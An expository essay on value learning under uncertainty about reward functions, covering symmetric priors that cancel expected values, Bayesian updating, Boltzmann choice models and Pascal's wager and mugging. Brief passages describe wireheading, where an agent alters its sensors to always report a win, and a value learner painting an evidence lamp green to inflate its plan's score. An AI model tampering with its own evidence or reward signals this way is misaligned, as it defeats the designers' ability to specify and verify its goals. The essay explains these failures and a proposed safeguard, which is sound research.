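# When priors over reward functions make expected values cancel, and how value learning avoids it

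## What does it mean to be uncertain about a reward function?

In value learning, an artificial agent starts with many candidate goals instead of a single goal written down by its designer. It gives each one a probability and revises the probabilities as evidence comes in. But if any goal might be the right one, so might its exact opposite, and an agent that gives both the same probability seems to have no reason to do one thing rather than another.

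### Rewards, policies and expected values

Each candidate goal is a reward function, a rule that gives each state, action or outcome a number measuring how good it is. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, use the example of chess, where a won position gets +1 and a lost one gets −1. Some authors write "utility function" instead. The essay *What is ambitious value learning?* treats the two terms as interchangeable, provided that either can depend on the agent's whole history.

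A policy is a rule that determines what the agent does in each situation. Researchers usually study policies in a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. An agent that follows a policy passes through a sequence of states and collects a reward at each. Later rewards usually count for less, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Because each next state is partly a matter of chance, the same policy can lead to many different sequences. The value of the policy is its expected total reward, which is the sum over all possible sequences of each sequence's total reward times its probability.

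Being uncertain about how the world works is different from being uncertain about what is good. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues, 2015) describes a retailer who suggests products to online customers. The retailer does not know how customers will respond, but he can count his profit when they check out. A value learner may know exactly what its actions will bring about and still not know whether the result is good. It may never find out by observing the result, because it has no observable measure of value like the retailer's profit.

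Several reward functions can explain the same expert behaviour. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a four-state process in which the expert keeps trying to return to one state, s₁. A high reward at s₁ would explain this, but so would a high reward at s₂ or s₃, because the expert's action in s₁ leads to each of them with probability 0.3. They therefore conclude that the learner needs a probability distribution over reward functions.

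### One button

In the simplest case of uncertainty about a reward function, an agent can either press a button or leave it alone. Pressing it is worth θ, and leaving it alone is worth 0. The agent knows that θ is either +1 or −1, but not which. There are two candidate reward functions, each the negative of the other.

The agent's prior is its probabilities over the candidates before it sees any evidence. If the prior gives probability p to θ = +1, the expected value of pressing is

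p × (+1) + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1.

At p = 0.6, pressing the button has an expected value of 0.2, which beats leaving it alone. At p = 0.5, the expected value is 0, so the two options tie. A theorem about symmetric priors extends this tie to any number of states and actions.

Suppose a lamp above the button glows green 80% of the time if θ = +1 and 20% of the time if θ = −1. These figures are the likelihoods of the two reward functions when the lamp is green. The likelihood of a reward function is the probability of the observed evidence if that reward function is the true one. The agent uses Bayes' rule to compute the posterior, which is its probabilities after seeing the evidence. It multiplies each prior probability by its likelihood, then rescales the products so that they sum to 1. With an even prior, a green lamp gives products of 0.4 and 0.1, so the posterior probability of θ = +1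 is 0.8 and the expected value of pressing is now 0.6. The arithmetic is simple, but someone has to supply the likelihoods, and that is the hard part.

### Dewey's value learners

In *Learning What to Value*, Dewey (2011) proposed an agent that follows this pattern. He was criticising reinforcement learning, in which an agent maximises the reward it expects to receive. Dewey argued that people have different goals, so very capable agents of this kind would often pursue goals that conflict with ours. For instance, Everitt and Hutter point out that a sufficiently intelligent player in the chess example could alter its own sensors so that they always report a win, a failure known as wireheading. Dewey's value learner instead maximises a utility function that it does not know at first, and its designer specifies what counts as evidence about that function.

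Write h for a complete history of the agent's actions and observations, and U for a candidate utility function. In simplified notation, the value of an action a is

V(a) = Σₕ P(h | a) Σ_U P(U | h) U(h).

For each history that might follow an action, the agent takes the value that each candidate U gives that history, weights it by the probability of U given the history, and adds the results. It then weights each history's total by the probability that the history follows the action, and adds again. The agent takes the action with the highest final total. The essay *Value learners & wireheading* stresses that the weights on the utility functions are the ones that would hold if that history came to pass, which can differ from the weights the agent has today.

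In the lamp example, an agent with an even prior could plan to press the button only if the lamp is green. The lamp is green half the time, and pressing is then worth 0.6. The rest of the time the agent doesn't press and gets 0. The plan is therefore worth 0.3, but it would be worth 0 if the agent valued every press using today's weights.

The same detail creates a weakness. Suppose the agent can paint the lamp green, and its evidence model makes no distinction between a painted lamp and a glowing one. Then "paint and press" scores 0.6, and the agent has fooled itself into a good opinion of its own plan. Everitt and Hutter remove the incentive in a one-step version of the problem. They allow the agent only those actions for which two predictions agree: the rewards it expects its sensors to report, and the rewards its beliefs about the true utility function imply. Under such actions the posterior,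 averaged over the evidence that might arrive, equals the prior. They compare this to a fridge. Deciding to look inside should not change anyone's view on whether there is milk, though seeing the milk should. For these permitted actions the value formula becomes

V(a) = Σₛ P(s | a) Σ_U P(U) U(s),

where s is the state that results. The agent scores each state by its average utility over the candidates.

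### Planning for the average

The mean reward function is the probability-weighted average of the candidate reward functions, taken state by state. If you average a fixed policy's value over all the candidates with the same probabilities, the result equals the policy's value under the mean reward function.

The proof takes two lines. Let w(π, s) be the expected number of times that an agent following policy π visits state s, with later visits discounted. Write R̄ for the mean reward function. Then

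V(π, R) = Σₛ w(π, s) R(s)

E[V(π, R)] = Σₛ w(π, s) E[R(s)] = V(π, R̄).

The first line holds because a policy's value is a sum of discounted rewards. The second holds because expectation is linear, which means that the expected value of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the expected values.

Ramachandran and Amir proved the result for finite Markov decision processes and concluded that an agent that wants the best result on average can plan as though R̄ were the true reward function. The resulting policy also minimises the expected shortfall from the best policy for the true R, since the best achievable value does not depend on what the agent picks. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) adapts the proof to processes that may have infinitely many states, provided that rewards are bounded and that there is either discounting or a limit on the number of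 steps that carry reward.

Here "fixed" means that the agent's choices do not depend on any evidence about the reward, which makes the policy a reward-ignoring policy. "Press if the lamp is green" is not a fixed policy, because an agent following it presses in 80% of the cases where pressing is good and in 20% of those where it is bad. The visit counts w then vary with R, so they cannot be moved outside the average. Once the agent has seen the lamp and expects no further evidence, the result applies again, with the posterior in place of the prior. Schwarzer and colleagues use it this way to conclude that the best policy, given some observed behaviour, is the best policy for the posterior mean reward.

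Maximizing the mean reward can lead to a different action than maximizing the most probable reward function. Suppose a household robot can tidy a desk or water the plants. One candidate reward function, with probability 0.3, gives 10 for tidying and 0 for watering. The other, with probability 0.7, gives 0 for tidying and 4 for watering. The mean rewards are 3 for tidying and 2.8 for watering, so the robot tidies, even though watering is probably the right choice. Whether tidying is sensible depends on the 10 and the 4 being on the same scale.

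### Shifting, scaling and reversing a reward function

For a single known reward function, much about the numbers is arbitrary. Multiply every reward by a positive number and add any constant, and the best option remains the best, a fact that *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) uses in one of its proofs. If pressing is worth 1 and leaving is worth 0, then 2 and 0 express the same preference, and so do 6 and 5. In a process that runs forever, adding c to the reward at every step adds c/(1 − γ) to the value of every policy, so the ranking stays put. (If the agent can end the process early the constant does matter, because a longer run collects it more often.)

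Multiplying by −1, however, reverses the ranking of policies, so the best becomes the worst. No choice of units or zero point turns R into −R, so the two count as opposed hypotheses rather than two descriptions of the same one.

Under uncertainty, adding a constant to every reward under one candidate still doesn't affect which option is better, but multiplying those rewards by a positive number can. Take the button with an even prior and add 5 to both options under θ = +1. Pressing now averages (6 − 1)/2 = 2.5 and leaving averages (5 + 0)/2 = 2.5, so they still tie. If we instead double the original rewards under θ = +1, that candidate expresses the same preference as before, but it now outweighs its rival in the average. Pressing is worth (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5, while leaving is still worth 0. The tie therefore depends on both the even probabilities and the common scale, and the designer has to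 assume both.

### A model of how people choose

A value learner's evidence often consists of what people do, and it needs likelihoods for that too. The standard model makes people Boltzmann-rational: they choose better options more often, with probability proportional to exp(β × value), where β measures their reliability. Suppose a person who knows θ stands in front of the button. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give a general formula, which for two options comes to

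P(press | θ) = exp(βθ) / (exp(βθ) + exp(0)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βθ)).

With β = 1, the person presses with probability 0.73 if θ = +1 and 0.27 if θ = −1. With β = 3, the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.05. At β = 0, the person presses half the time whatever θ is, and as β grows without limit, the probability of picking the better option approaches 1. In a longer task, an action's value has to include its later consequences, so Ramachandran and Amir use the value of taking the action and then acting optimally afterward in the exponent.

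The formula came to robotics from mathematical psychology. *LESS is More* (2020) traces it to Luce's choice axiom and the assumption that an option's desirability is an exponential function of its reward. Jeon and colleagues justify it differently, by showing that the Boltzmann form is the maximum-entropy distribution for a person who settles for choices that fall short of the best by ε on average. Roughly, this means it assumes the least beyond that shortfall. In the button example with β = 1 and θ = +1, the shortfall is 0.27, because 27% of the time the person forgoes a reward of 1.

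Neither argument shows that the model describes people accurately. *LESS is More* discusses a defect known for decades, which is that duplicate options distort the model's probabilities. Adding a second, identical button beside the first raises the predicted chance that the person presses either one from 0.73 to 0.84 (again with β = 1 and θ = +1), although the choice is effectively the same. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) mentions an alternative, random-utility models, which are common in marketing research and assume that people maximise a utility perturbed by random noise.

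Another difficulty is that β and the size of the reward enter the formula only as a product. A person with β = 2 and rewards of ±1 behaves exactly like a person with β = 1 and rewards of ±2, so choices alone cannot distinguish reliability from strength of preference. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that estimating β requires calibrating against a known reward function, and that the common form of the model sets β to 1.

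Developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback, the subject of that survey, to train language models on people's choices between pairs of answers, and they still usually model the people choosing with the Boltzmann formula. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) object to the single fixed β because cognitive biases, unlike random noise, push many people the same way on the same question. They have a language model estimate how likely each choice is to reflect a bias, and they lower β for the suspect choices. Because their β stays between 0 and 1, a suspect choice can lose nearly all its weight but never counts as evidence for the opposite preference.

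## When does a symmetric prior make every action equally good?

Pressing the button and leaving it alone tied at even odds. All actions also tie in decisions of any size if the agent's prior is sign-symmetric, meaning that it stays the same when you replace every reward function R with its negative, −R. For example, such an agent considers "win the chess game" and "lose the chess game" equally probable goals.

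### The cancellation theorem

If the prior is sign-symmetric and every policy's expected value is finite, then every reward-ignoring policy has an expected value of 0.

The proof uses the discounted visit counts w(π, s) again. A reward-ignoring policy visits the same states equally often whichever reward function is the true one, so reversing the rewards reverses its value:

V(π, −R) = Σₛ w(π, s) × (−R(s)) = −V(π, R).

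The prior gives R and −R the same probability, so swapping one for the other inside the average changes nothing:

E[V(π, R)] = E[V(π, −R)] = −E[V(π, R)].

Only 0 equals its own negative, so the expected value is 0.

Under a symmetric prior, even an elaborate policy has the same expected value as a random one. If the two equally likely goals are winning at chess and losing at chess, a program that always wins scores +1 under the first and −1 under the second, so its expected score is 0. A program that moves at random also has an expected score of 0.

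Suppose an agent must choose among three actions, A, B and C, whose rewards are equally likely to be (3, −1, 0) or (−3, 1, 0). A averages (3 − 3)/2 = 0, B averages (−1 + 1)/2 = 0, and C is worth 0 either way. Flipping a coin between A and B is worth +1 under the first candidate reward function and −1 under the second, which also averages 0. The choice still matters a great deal, although the averages don't show it. A is the best action and B the worst under the first candidate, the order is reversed under the second, and the size of A's reward or penalty is three times that of B's under both.

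The cancellation also requires the two reward functions to be exactly equally likely. If (3, −1, 0) has probability p and its negation has probability 1 − p, the mean rewards are (2p − 1) × (3, −1, 0). At p = 0.51 they are 0.06, −0.02 and 0, so the agent picks A, just as it would at p = 0.99.

The theorem doesn't apply to policies that respond to evidence about the reward, such as "press if the lamp is green". That policy's values under the two candidate reward functions are 0.8 and −0.2, which average to 0.3 instead of cancelling.

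If an agent is also unsure how the world works, the symmetry has to hold separately for each way the world might work. Suppose θ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, but the button jams whenever θ = −1. Pressing is then worth +1 half the time and 0 the other half, so its expected value is 0.5 even though the prior over θ is symmetric.

### Ties without sign symmetry

Sign symmetry is sufficient for a tie but not necessary. For example, a button worth +2 with probability 1/3 and −1 with probability 2/3 also has an expected value of 0. A tie requires only that all the available policies have the same value under the mean reward function, because the expected value of a policy that ignores reward depends on the prior only through that mean.

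For example, suppose each action's reward is independent of the others and uniform between 0 and 1. Every action has an expected reward of 0.5, so they all tie, even though this prior rules out negative rewards. Subtracting 0.5 from every reward would make this prior sign-symmetric, but actions can also tie under priors that can't be made sign-symmetric by subtracting a constant. Suppose each of three actions independently has a reward of 10 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. Every action then has an expected reward of 1. The probability that exactly one action has a higher reward than the other two is 0.243, while the probability that exactly one has a lower reward than the other two is only 0.027, so no shift can make this prior sign-symmetric.

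Both priors have permutation symmetry, meaning they stay the same when any two actions swap their rewards. If swapping two actions' rewards leaves the prior unchanged, those actions must have the same average reward. This symmetry is therefore enough to make an agent indifferent between actions, even if the prior doesn't give each goal and its opposite the same probability.

In longer tasks, whether the agent is indifferent depends on the mean reward of each state. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call two reward functions behaviourally equivalent if they have the same optimal policies in every environment with those states, whatever the actions and their effects. They prove that a constant reward function is equivalent only to other constant ones, so the agent is indifferent in every such environment only if the mean reward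 is the same in every state. If it were higher at state s than at state t, the agent would have a preference in any environment where it could choose one of them and stay there. In a single environment, the agent can still be indifferent when the mean reward varies among states that every policy visits equally often, such as the starting state.

Amin and Singh tried to infer an agent's reward function by watching it act in several environments. They point out that no number of such experiments can rule out a constant reward function, because every policy is optimal for it. Every policy is also optimal for an agent whose candidate reward functions cancel in expectation, so the theory can't be used to predict what that agent will do.

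### Why the zero has no meaning

The theorem gives every policy a value of 0, but the agent's choice depends only on differences between policies' values, so the 0 doesn't mean that the agent expects a neutral outcome. Adding 10 to every reward in the three-action example changes the candidates to (13, 9, 10) and (7, 11, 10), and every action now averages 10. The prior is no longer sign-symmetric, but the agent faces the same choice because the differences are still all 0.

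The exception is an agent that can end the process early. *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (Alexander and Hutter, 2021) illustrates this with two slot machines. The first always pays between 0 and 1 dollars. The second is the same machine with a dollar subtracted from each payment, so it always pays between −1 and 0 dollars. A player should never quit the first machine but should quit the second immediately.

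The same shift can break a tie. Suppose an agent collects a reward at each step, without discounting, and can stop after 1 step or carry on for 10. Its prior for each reward is uniform over a range of width 1.

| Range of rewards | Stop after 1 step | Carry on for 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 5 |
| −0.5 to 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 to 0 | −0.5 | −5 |

Only the sign-symmetric prior, in the middle row, produces a tie. Zero matters here because the agent gets zero reward for each step it doesn't take. The range of rewards therefore affects whether the agent prefers to keep running, even if the designer chose that range only for convenience.

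### Does rescaling help?

The problem may come from the raw reward values, in which case the designer should put every candidate reward function on a standard scale before averaging. Amin and Singh subtract a reward function's lowest value and divide by its range, so that (1, 2, 3, 4) becomes (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1). They do this to give each set of preferences a single representation, but a designer could also use it to prepare candidates for averaging.

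Rescaling each reward function to run from 0 to 1 does not break the tie. If R becomes U, then −R becomes 1 − U, because negation swaps the best and worst states. When R and −R are equally likely, the average of U and 1 − U is ½ in every state. In the three-action example, (3, −1, 0) becomes (1, 0, ¼) and (−3, 1, 0) becomes (0, 1, ¾), so each action averages ½.

A rescaling can break the tie only if it treats a function and its reverse differently. Suppose the designer divides each original candidate by its highest reward, so that the best action is always worth 1. The candidates become (1, −⅓, 0) and (−3, 1, 0). The actions' average rewards are then −1, ⅓ and 0, so the agent chooses B. This preference comes entirely from the designer's arbitrary choice of zero, because the rule measures how far the best action lies above zero.

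There is also a positive argument for a common scale when two utility functions assign the same set of values to the options, but in a different order. In *A permutation argument for comparing utility functions*, Stuart Armstrong (2017) proposes that an agent torn between two such functions should think of itself as having one known utility function and being unsure which option has which result. The agent can then average over the possible results, as it would under ordinary uncertainty. The button fits this description. On the 0-to-1 scale, one option is worth 1 and the other 0, and the agent doesn't know which is which. At even odds, each has an expected value of ½.

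A commenter on the essay suspected that Armstrong's conclusion was unjustified, because he had to choose how to match the options to the results of the single utility function. Armstrong replied that every matching leads to the same recommendation. However, the argument doesn't cover the three-action example, because (1, 0, ¼) and (0, 1, ¾) don't contain the same values. Armstrong says the argument suggests but doesn't prove that each utility function should have its own normalisation.

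### Priors without a mean, and other decision rules

The theorem requires the expected value to exist, and some symmetric priors don't have one. Suppose the button's worth is +2ᵏ or −2ᵏ, each with probability 1/2ᵏ⁺¹, for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The probabilities add up to 1, and every positive value has an equally probable negative partner. Each positive value contributes 2ᵏ/2ᵏ⁺¹ = ½ to the sum that would give the expected value, and each negative value contributes −½. The total is 0 if you add the contributions in positive-negative pairs, but it grows without limit if you add two positive ones for every negative one. Since the total depends on the order and no order is the right one, pressing the button has no expected value.

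The Cauchy distribution is a continuous example of the same defect. Its density, 1/(π(1 + θ²)), is symmetric about 0, but very large values are not rare enough for the mean to exist. If you average over the range from −a to a and let a grow, you get 0. If you use the range from −a to 2a, which also grows to cover every value, you get (ln 2)/π, or about 0.22. So symmetry does not make the button worth 0 under a Cauchy prior. Bounding the rewards and discounting later ones removes the problem, because the value of every policy is then bounded. Infinite rewards bring it back in another form, which matters for Pascal's wager.

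The theorem also covers only agents that rank actions by their average reward. In the three-action example, an agent that looks only at the worst case chooses C, because its reward can't go below 0, and other risk-averse rules can also favour C. An agent that maximises its chance of picking the best action never picks C and is indifferent between A and B, which each have a 50% chance of being best.

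### Alexander and Hutter's result for whole environments

Alexander and Hutter prove a version of the cancellation theorem in which the agent doesn't know how the world works either. They start from a measure of intelligence that Shane Legg and Hutter proposed in 2007. An agent, in their sense, is a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history of observations, rewards and actions. An environment is a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward in response. The agent's score is

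Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ),

where μ ranges over computable environments and V(π, μ) is the expected total reward of agent π in environment μ. K(μ), the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so the weights work like a prior that favours simple environments, although they need not add up to 1.

Legg and Hutter allowed only rewards between 0 and 1. Alexander and Hutter also allow punishments, with rewards between −1 and 1. The total reward then never converges in some environments, such as one where rewards alternate between −1 and +1 forever. Alexander and Hutter therefore keep only environments in which every agent's expected total reward exists and lies between −1 and 1, so the weighted sum of these totals over environments doesn't depend on the order of its terms.

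They then define a mirror image for each environment and each agent. The dual environment μ′ behaves exactly like μ except that every reward has the opposite sign. The dual agent π′ acts as π would if π mistook rewards for punishments and punishments for rewards. Put π′ in μ′ and the two reversals offset each other. The agent takes the same actions with the same probabilities as π does in μ, and collects the opposite rewards, so V(π′, μ′) = −V(π, μ). Applying this to π′ instead of π, whose dual is π again, gives

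V(π, μ′) = −V(π′, μ).

In words, an agent does as well in the reversed environment as its dual does badly in the original.

For the totals to cancel, μ and μ′ must also have the same weight. In an ordinary programming language they might not. If a program for μ′ needed three more bits than a program for μ to say "and reverse the rewards", μ′ would get one eighth of the weight. Alexander and Hutter remove this difference by changing the language. They take any universal machine, which amounts to a general-purpose programming language, and require every program to begin with one of two keywords, POS or NEG, each a single bit long. After POS, the rest of the program runs as it did in the old language. After NEG, the machine reverses the rewards in the history before passing it to the program, and then reverses the reward that comes out. Any program for μ becomes a program for μ′ of the same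 length when you change the keyword, so K(μ) = K(μ′). (The construction also needs an encoding in which the machine can tell where the history begins, and they note that such encodings exist.)

Their Theorem 14 says that on a machine with this symmetry, Υ(π′) = −Υ(π). The proof is short:

Υ(π′) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π′, μ)
= −Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ′)
= −Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ′)) V(π, μ′)
= −Υ(π).

The second line uses the relation between an agent and its dual, and the third uses the equal complexities. The last line holds because μ′, like μ, ranges over all the permitted environments.

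An agent that ignores rewards therefore scores 0 (Corollary 16). It acts the same way when the rewards change sign, so it is its own dual, and its score must equal its own negative. Alexander and Hutter give the example of an agent that blindly repeats one action. It loses as much through bad luck in the dual environment as it earns through good luck in the original.

The POS and NEG machine shows that a symmetric prior over environments exists, but not that an agent should have one. Alexander and Hutter argue that it should, because counting rewards as positive is only a convention, and an unbiased program should state which convention it follows. They acknowledge that much depends on this symmetry requirement. Without it, you could design a machine on which every agent scores above 0, by assigning a very short program to an environment that gives every agent a reward of +1.

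They also leave an exercise that distinguishes sign symmetry from permutation symmetry. If the machine gives an environment the same complexity after any relabelling of the actions, relabelling an agent's actions doesn't change its score. Agents that each repeat a single action therefore all get the same score, though it isn't necessarily 0. That score can differ from the score of an agent that alternates between two actions, because no relabelling turns repetition into alternation.

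### Agents that respond to reward

The corollary does not cover agents that use the rewards they receive. Suppose an environment lasts ten rounds and offers two levers. Each pull of the left lever gives a reward of 0.1, and each pull of the right lever gives −0.1. In the dual environment, these rewards are swapped. An agent that always pulls the left lever earns 1 in the first environment and −1 in the dual, for an average of 0. Another agent tries the left lever once, keeps pulling it if the reward is positive, and otherwise switches to the right lever for the remaining rounds. It earns 1 in the first environment. In the dual, it loses 0.1 and then earns 0.1 nine times, for a total of 0.8, so its average across the two environments is 0.9.

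The agent's dual, which keeps pulling whichever lever gives negative reward, averages −0.9. By Theorem 14, every agent that scores above 0 has a dual that scores equally far below 0.

Alexander, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence*, call an agent self-dual if swapping rewards and punishments leaves its behaviour unchanged. Every agent that ignores rewards is self-dual, but so is an agent that switches levers after any large reward or punishment. All self-dual agents score 0 on a symmetric measure, so an agent can get a different score only if its reaction depends on the sign of the reward.

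The converse also holds. If every self-dual agent scores 0, then every agent's score is the negative of its dual's. The proof combines an agent and its dual into a single agent that behaves as though it had flipped a fair coin at the start to decide which of the two to be. The combined agent is self-dual, so it scores 0. Its score is also the average of the two agents' scores, so each of those must be the negative of the other.

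Another theorem in the same paper shows how an agent can do better than 0 when the average reward is 0. Alexander and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, an agent's average performance over many environments equals its performance in a single constructed environment. This resembles planning for the mean reward function, but it also works for agents that respond to reward. The constructed environment uses Bayes' rule to set the probability of each new reward from the history so far, rather than paying the average reward at every step. With the two levers equally weighted, the first pull of the left lever pays +0.1 or −0.1 with equal probability, and every later payment is consistent with the first. Both levers have an average reward of 0 before that pull, but afterward the agent knows which is better.

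Dewey's value learners have no reward signal to react to in this way, so they need other evidence about the sign.

### Earlier versions of the idea

Researchers first sought this symmetry to make intelligence tests fair. In *Measuring universal intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) noticed that when all rewards are positive, even a random agent's score keeps rising as the test goes on. They proposed balanced environments, in which rewards lie between −1 and 1 and a random agent's expected total reward is 0.

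Balance is a weaker condition than sign symmetry, as one of their examples shows. A robot faces three cells, each with a button, and sees a white ball in one cell and a black ball in another. The button for the white ball's cell earns +1, the one for the black ball's cell earns −1, and the remaining button earns 0. The balls appear in four equally likely arrangements. The white ball is in cell 1 in two of them, and the black ball never is. Always pressing button 1 therefore averages ½ per round, while always pressing button 2 or always pressing button 3 averages −¼. Pressing at random averages 0, so the environment is balanced, even though a robot can average ½ without paying attention to the rewards. Cancelling that advantage would require adding the dual environment, in which the rewards for the two balls are swapped, and giving it equal weight.

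Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, added the duals. They turned the 2007 measure into a practical test by generating random programs in a minimal programming language to serve as environments. The first bit of each program determined whether its rewards were reversed. Setting this bit at random gives a randomly acting agent an expected score of 0. Alexander and Hutter later developed this reward reversal into POS and NEG.

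In the experiments, the random agent did score 0. The agents that learned from reward scored far higher, including the simplest one plotted, which only tracked each action's average reward and usually chose the action with the highest average. Individual rewards were between −100 and +100, and the axis for the learners' scores runs from 35 to 60.

To reduce noise, Legg and Veness ran every program twice, once with the first bit off and once with it on. The random agent's two results had a very strong negative correlation, so a gain in one run tended to come with a loss in the other. For the other agents, pairing the runs typically improved the test's efficiency by a factor of less than 1.5. A learner can do well in both runs, so its results offset each other much less.

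## Is this the same cancellation as in Pascal's wager?

Blaise Pascal argued that you should believe in God even if you think it unlikely that he exists, because the reward for believing would be infinite. Critics often reply that some other god might reward the opposite choice, so the two prospects offset each other. Pascal's gambler is then averaging over opposed hypotheses, as a value learner does with R and −R, although the gambler's hypotheses are about what exists rather than what is good. The two averages behave differently because Pascal's stakes are infinite.

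### The wager and the coin toss

In *Waging War on Pascal's Wager*, Hájek (2003) presents the argument as a table of utilities, where f₁, f₂ and f₃ are any finite numbers.

| | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | f₂ |
| Wager against God | f₁ | f₃ |

Wagering for God means adopting a way of life that fosters belief and keeping to it until you die. If God exists with probability p, wagering for him has an expected utility of p × ∞ + (1 − p) × f₂, where f₂ is the finite utility of wagering for him if he doesn't exist. This sum is infinite for any p above 0, because infinity times a positive number is infinite, while wagering against God has a finite expected utility. A one-in-a-billion chance that God exists therefore supports the wager as strongly as an even chance.

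Hájek accepts all of this for the sake of argument and shows that the conclusion still doesn't follow. If you toss a coin and wager for God only if it lands heads, your expected utility is half of infinity plus something finite, which is still infinite. The same is true if you wager only when a die lands on 6. It is even true if you go and have a beer, since there is some chance you will end up wagering for God anyway. Every action has the same infinite expected utility, so expected utility gives you no reason to choose one over another. Hájek concludes that decision theory cannot use infinite utilities in this naive way, because practical reasoning is plainly not useless.

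Pascal's argument also ends in a tie between all actions, but nothing in it cancels. Every action has some chance of an infinite reward, so its expected value is infinite however small that chance is. Under a sign-symmetric prior, the actions tie because gains and losses of the same finite size are equally likely and cancel out.

In 1994, George Schlesinger proposed one repair, an added rule that you should maximise your probability of salvation. Outright wagering then beats the coin toss. Hájek and Jackson, in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, point out that if you can really choose only to try to believe, or to intend to, it is no longer obvious which option makes salvation most likely.

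### Why opposed infinities don't add up to zero

The philosopher Denis Diderot raised the many-gods objection in the eighteenth century. Suppose there might be two gods, each of whom gives an infinite reward only to his own followers. Following either one then has infinite expected utility, so Pascal's argument gives no reason to follow one rather than the other.

A closer counterpart to −R is a god who punishes those who wager for him and rewards those who don't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* credits this "perverse master" to a 1983 work by Michael Martin. If his punishments are infinite too, and if Pascal's God has probability p and the perverse master has probability q, the infinite part of the expected utility of wagering is

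p × ∞ − q × ∞ = ∞ − ∞.

This sum is undefined even when p = q, because ∞ − ∞ has no value. If ∞ − ∞ were 0, you could replace the first ∞ with ∞ + 1, which is also ∞, and the same sum would come to 1. Unequal probabilities don't help, because 0.9 × ∞ and 0.1 × ∞ are both ∞.

Replacing each infinity with a large number n shows what goes wrong. The sum becomes (p − q)n, which is 0 if p = q. Otherwise, as n increases, the sum rises without limit if p > q and falls without limit if p < q. Even when p = q, the sum is 0 only if the reward and the punishment are the same size. If the reward is 2n and the punishment is n, the sum is pn, which also grows without limit.

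Some number systems allow infinities to cancel. One of Hájek's four reformulations of the wager uses John Conway's surreal numbers, which include infinite numbers that obey the ordinary rules of arithmetic. If salvation is worth such a number, ω, then half of ω is less than ω, so tossing a coin to decide whether to wager is worse than wagering outright. Also, 0.5ω − 0.5ω = 0, as in the finite case. But 0.501ω − 0.499ω = 0.002ω, which is infinite and outweighs any finite loss.

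Hájek has a different worry about surreal utilities. They make ω + 1 greater than ω, whereas Pascal held that nothing could be better than salvation. Others are willing to give up that part of Pascal's theology. Hájek and Jackson report Jackson and Rogers's argument that a 0.9 chance of an infinite reward is obviously better than a 0.1 chance, and that this is far more plausible than the claim that salvation is the best possible thing.

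### Pascal's mugging

The wager doesn't need an infinite reward. Hájek and Jackson note that Pascal has a finite audience, so there is a lowest positive probability that anyone in it assigns to God's existence. If that probability is one in a million and wagering means giving up 1 unit of utility, any reward above a million units is enough to persuade everyone.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's post *Pascal's Mugging* turns this into a problem for agents that use simplicity to set their priors. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people if you refuse. Each extra arrow repeats the operation before it, so 3^3 is 27, 3^^3 is 3^27, or 7,625,597,484,987, and 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents containing that many 3s. 3^^^^3 is vastly larger again. Yet a short program can specify it, so a prior that halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit hardly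 lowers the threat's probability for its size. If a character takes 8 bits, an extra arrow divides the probability by about 256 but multiplies the number of victims by a vastly larger factor.

A common reply is that an opposite hypothesis cancels the threat. Perhaps the stranger will kill the same number of people if you do pay. If the two hypotheses are equally likely, the expected deaths are the same whether or not you pay, so you are better off keeping your five dollars.

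The cancellation only works if the two probabilities match almost exactly. Suppose the threat would kill 10³⁰ people, a tiny number by the mugger's standards, and is genuine with probability 10⁻²⁰, while the opposite hypothesis is one part in a million less likely. The probabilities differ by only 10⁻²⁶, but multiplying that by the stake gives 10,000 expected deaths, so you should pay. If the difference went the other way, you would have an equally strong reason to refuse, and the five dollars would hardly matter in either case.

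There is also some reason to expect the probabilities to differ. If you type a random string of letters, you have no evidence on whether this will save the universe or destroy it, so it is at least plausible that the two are equally likely. But the stranger has said what he will do. His word is very weak evidence, but it probably supports the threat he made more than its reverse. If you think he is more likely to punish people who give in to threats, the probabilities still differ, and you have a reason to refuse. The same question arises for every other far-fetched hypothesis under which your options might lead to different outcomes, and nothing guarantees that the probabilities balance in every case.

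### De Blanc's result

Peter de Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, proved that under certain conditions, the sum of probability-weighted utilities over all these hypotheses, however far-fetched, does not converge. Under those conditions, the agent can't use such sums to compare its options.

His agent chooses a number as its action, and an unknown environment returns another number. The result has three conditions:

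- The agent gives some probability to every computable environment that fits the finite data it has seen.
- These probabilities may shrink as the hypotheses get more complex, but they stay above some positive computable function.
- The agent's utility depends on the number it gets back, and the size of that utility, positive or negative, is at least as large as some computable function that grows without limit.

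The expected utility of any action the agent hasn't tried is then undefined.

The reason is that short programs can produce enormous outputs. The largest output of any halting program of a given length grows faster than every computable function of that length. The utilities grow at this pace, while the probabilities shrink no faster than a computable function. Their products therefore don't shrink towards 0, so the infinite sum of those products never settles on a value. Pairing each large gain with an equal loss doesn't solve this, just as it didn't for the button worth ±2ᵏ. The button's probabilities were contrived, but here the problem follows from being open-minded about the environment.

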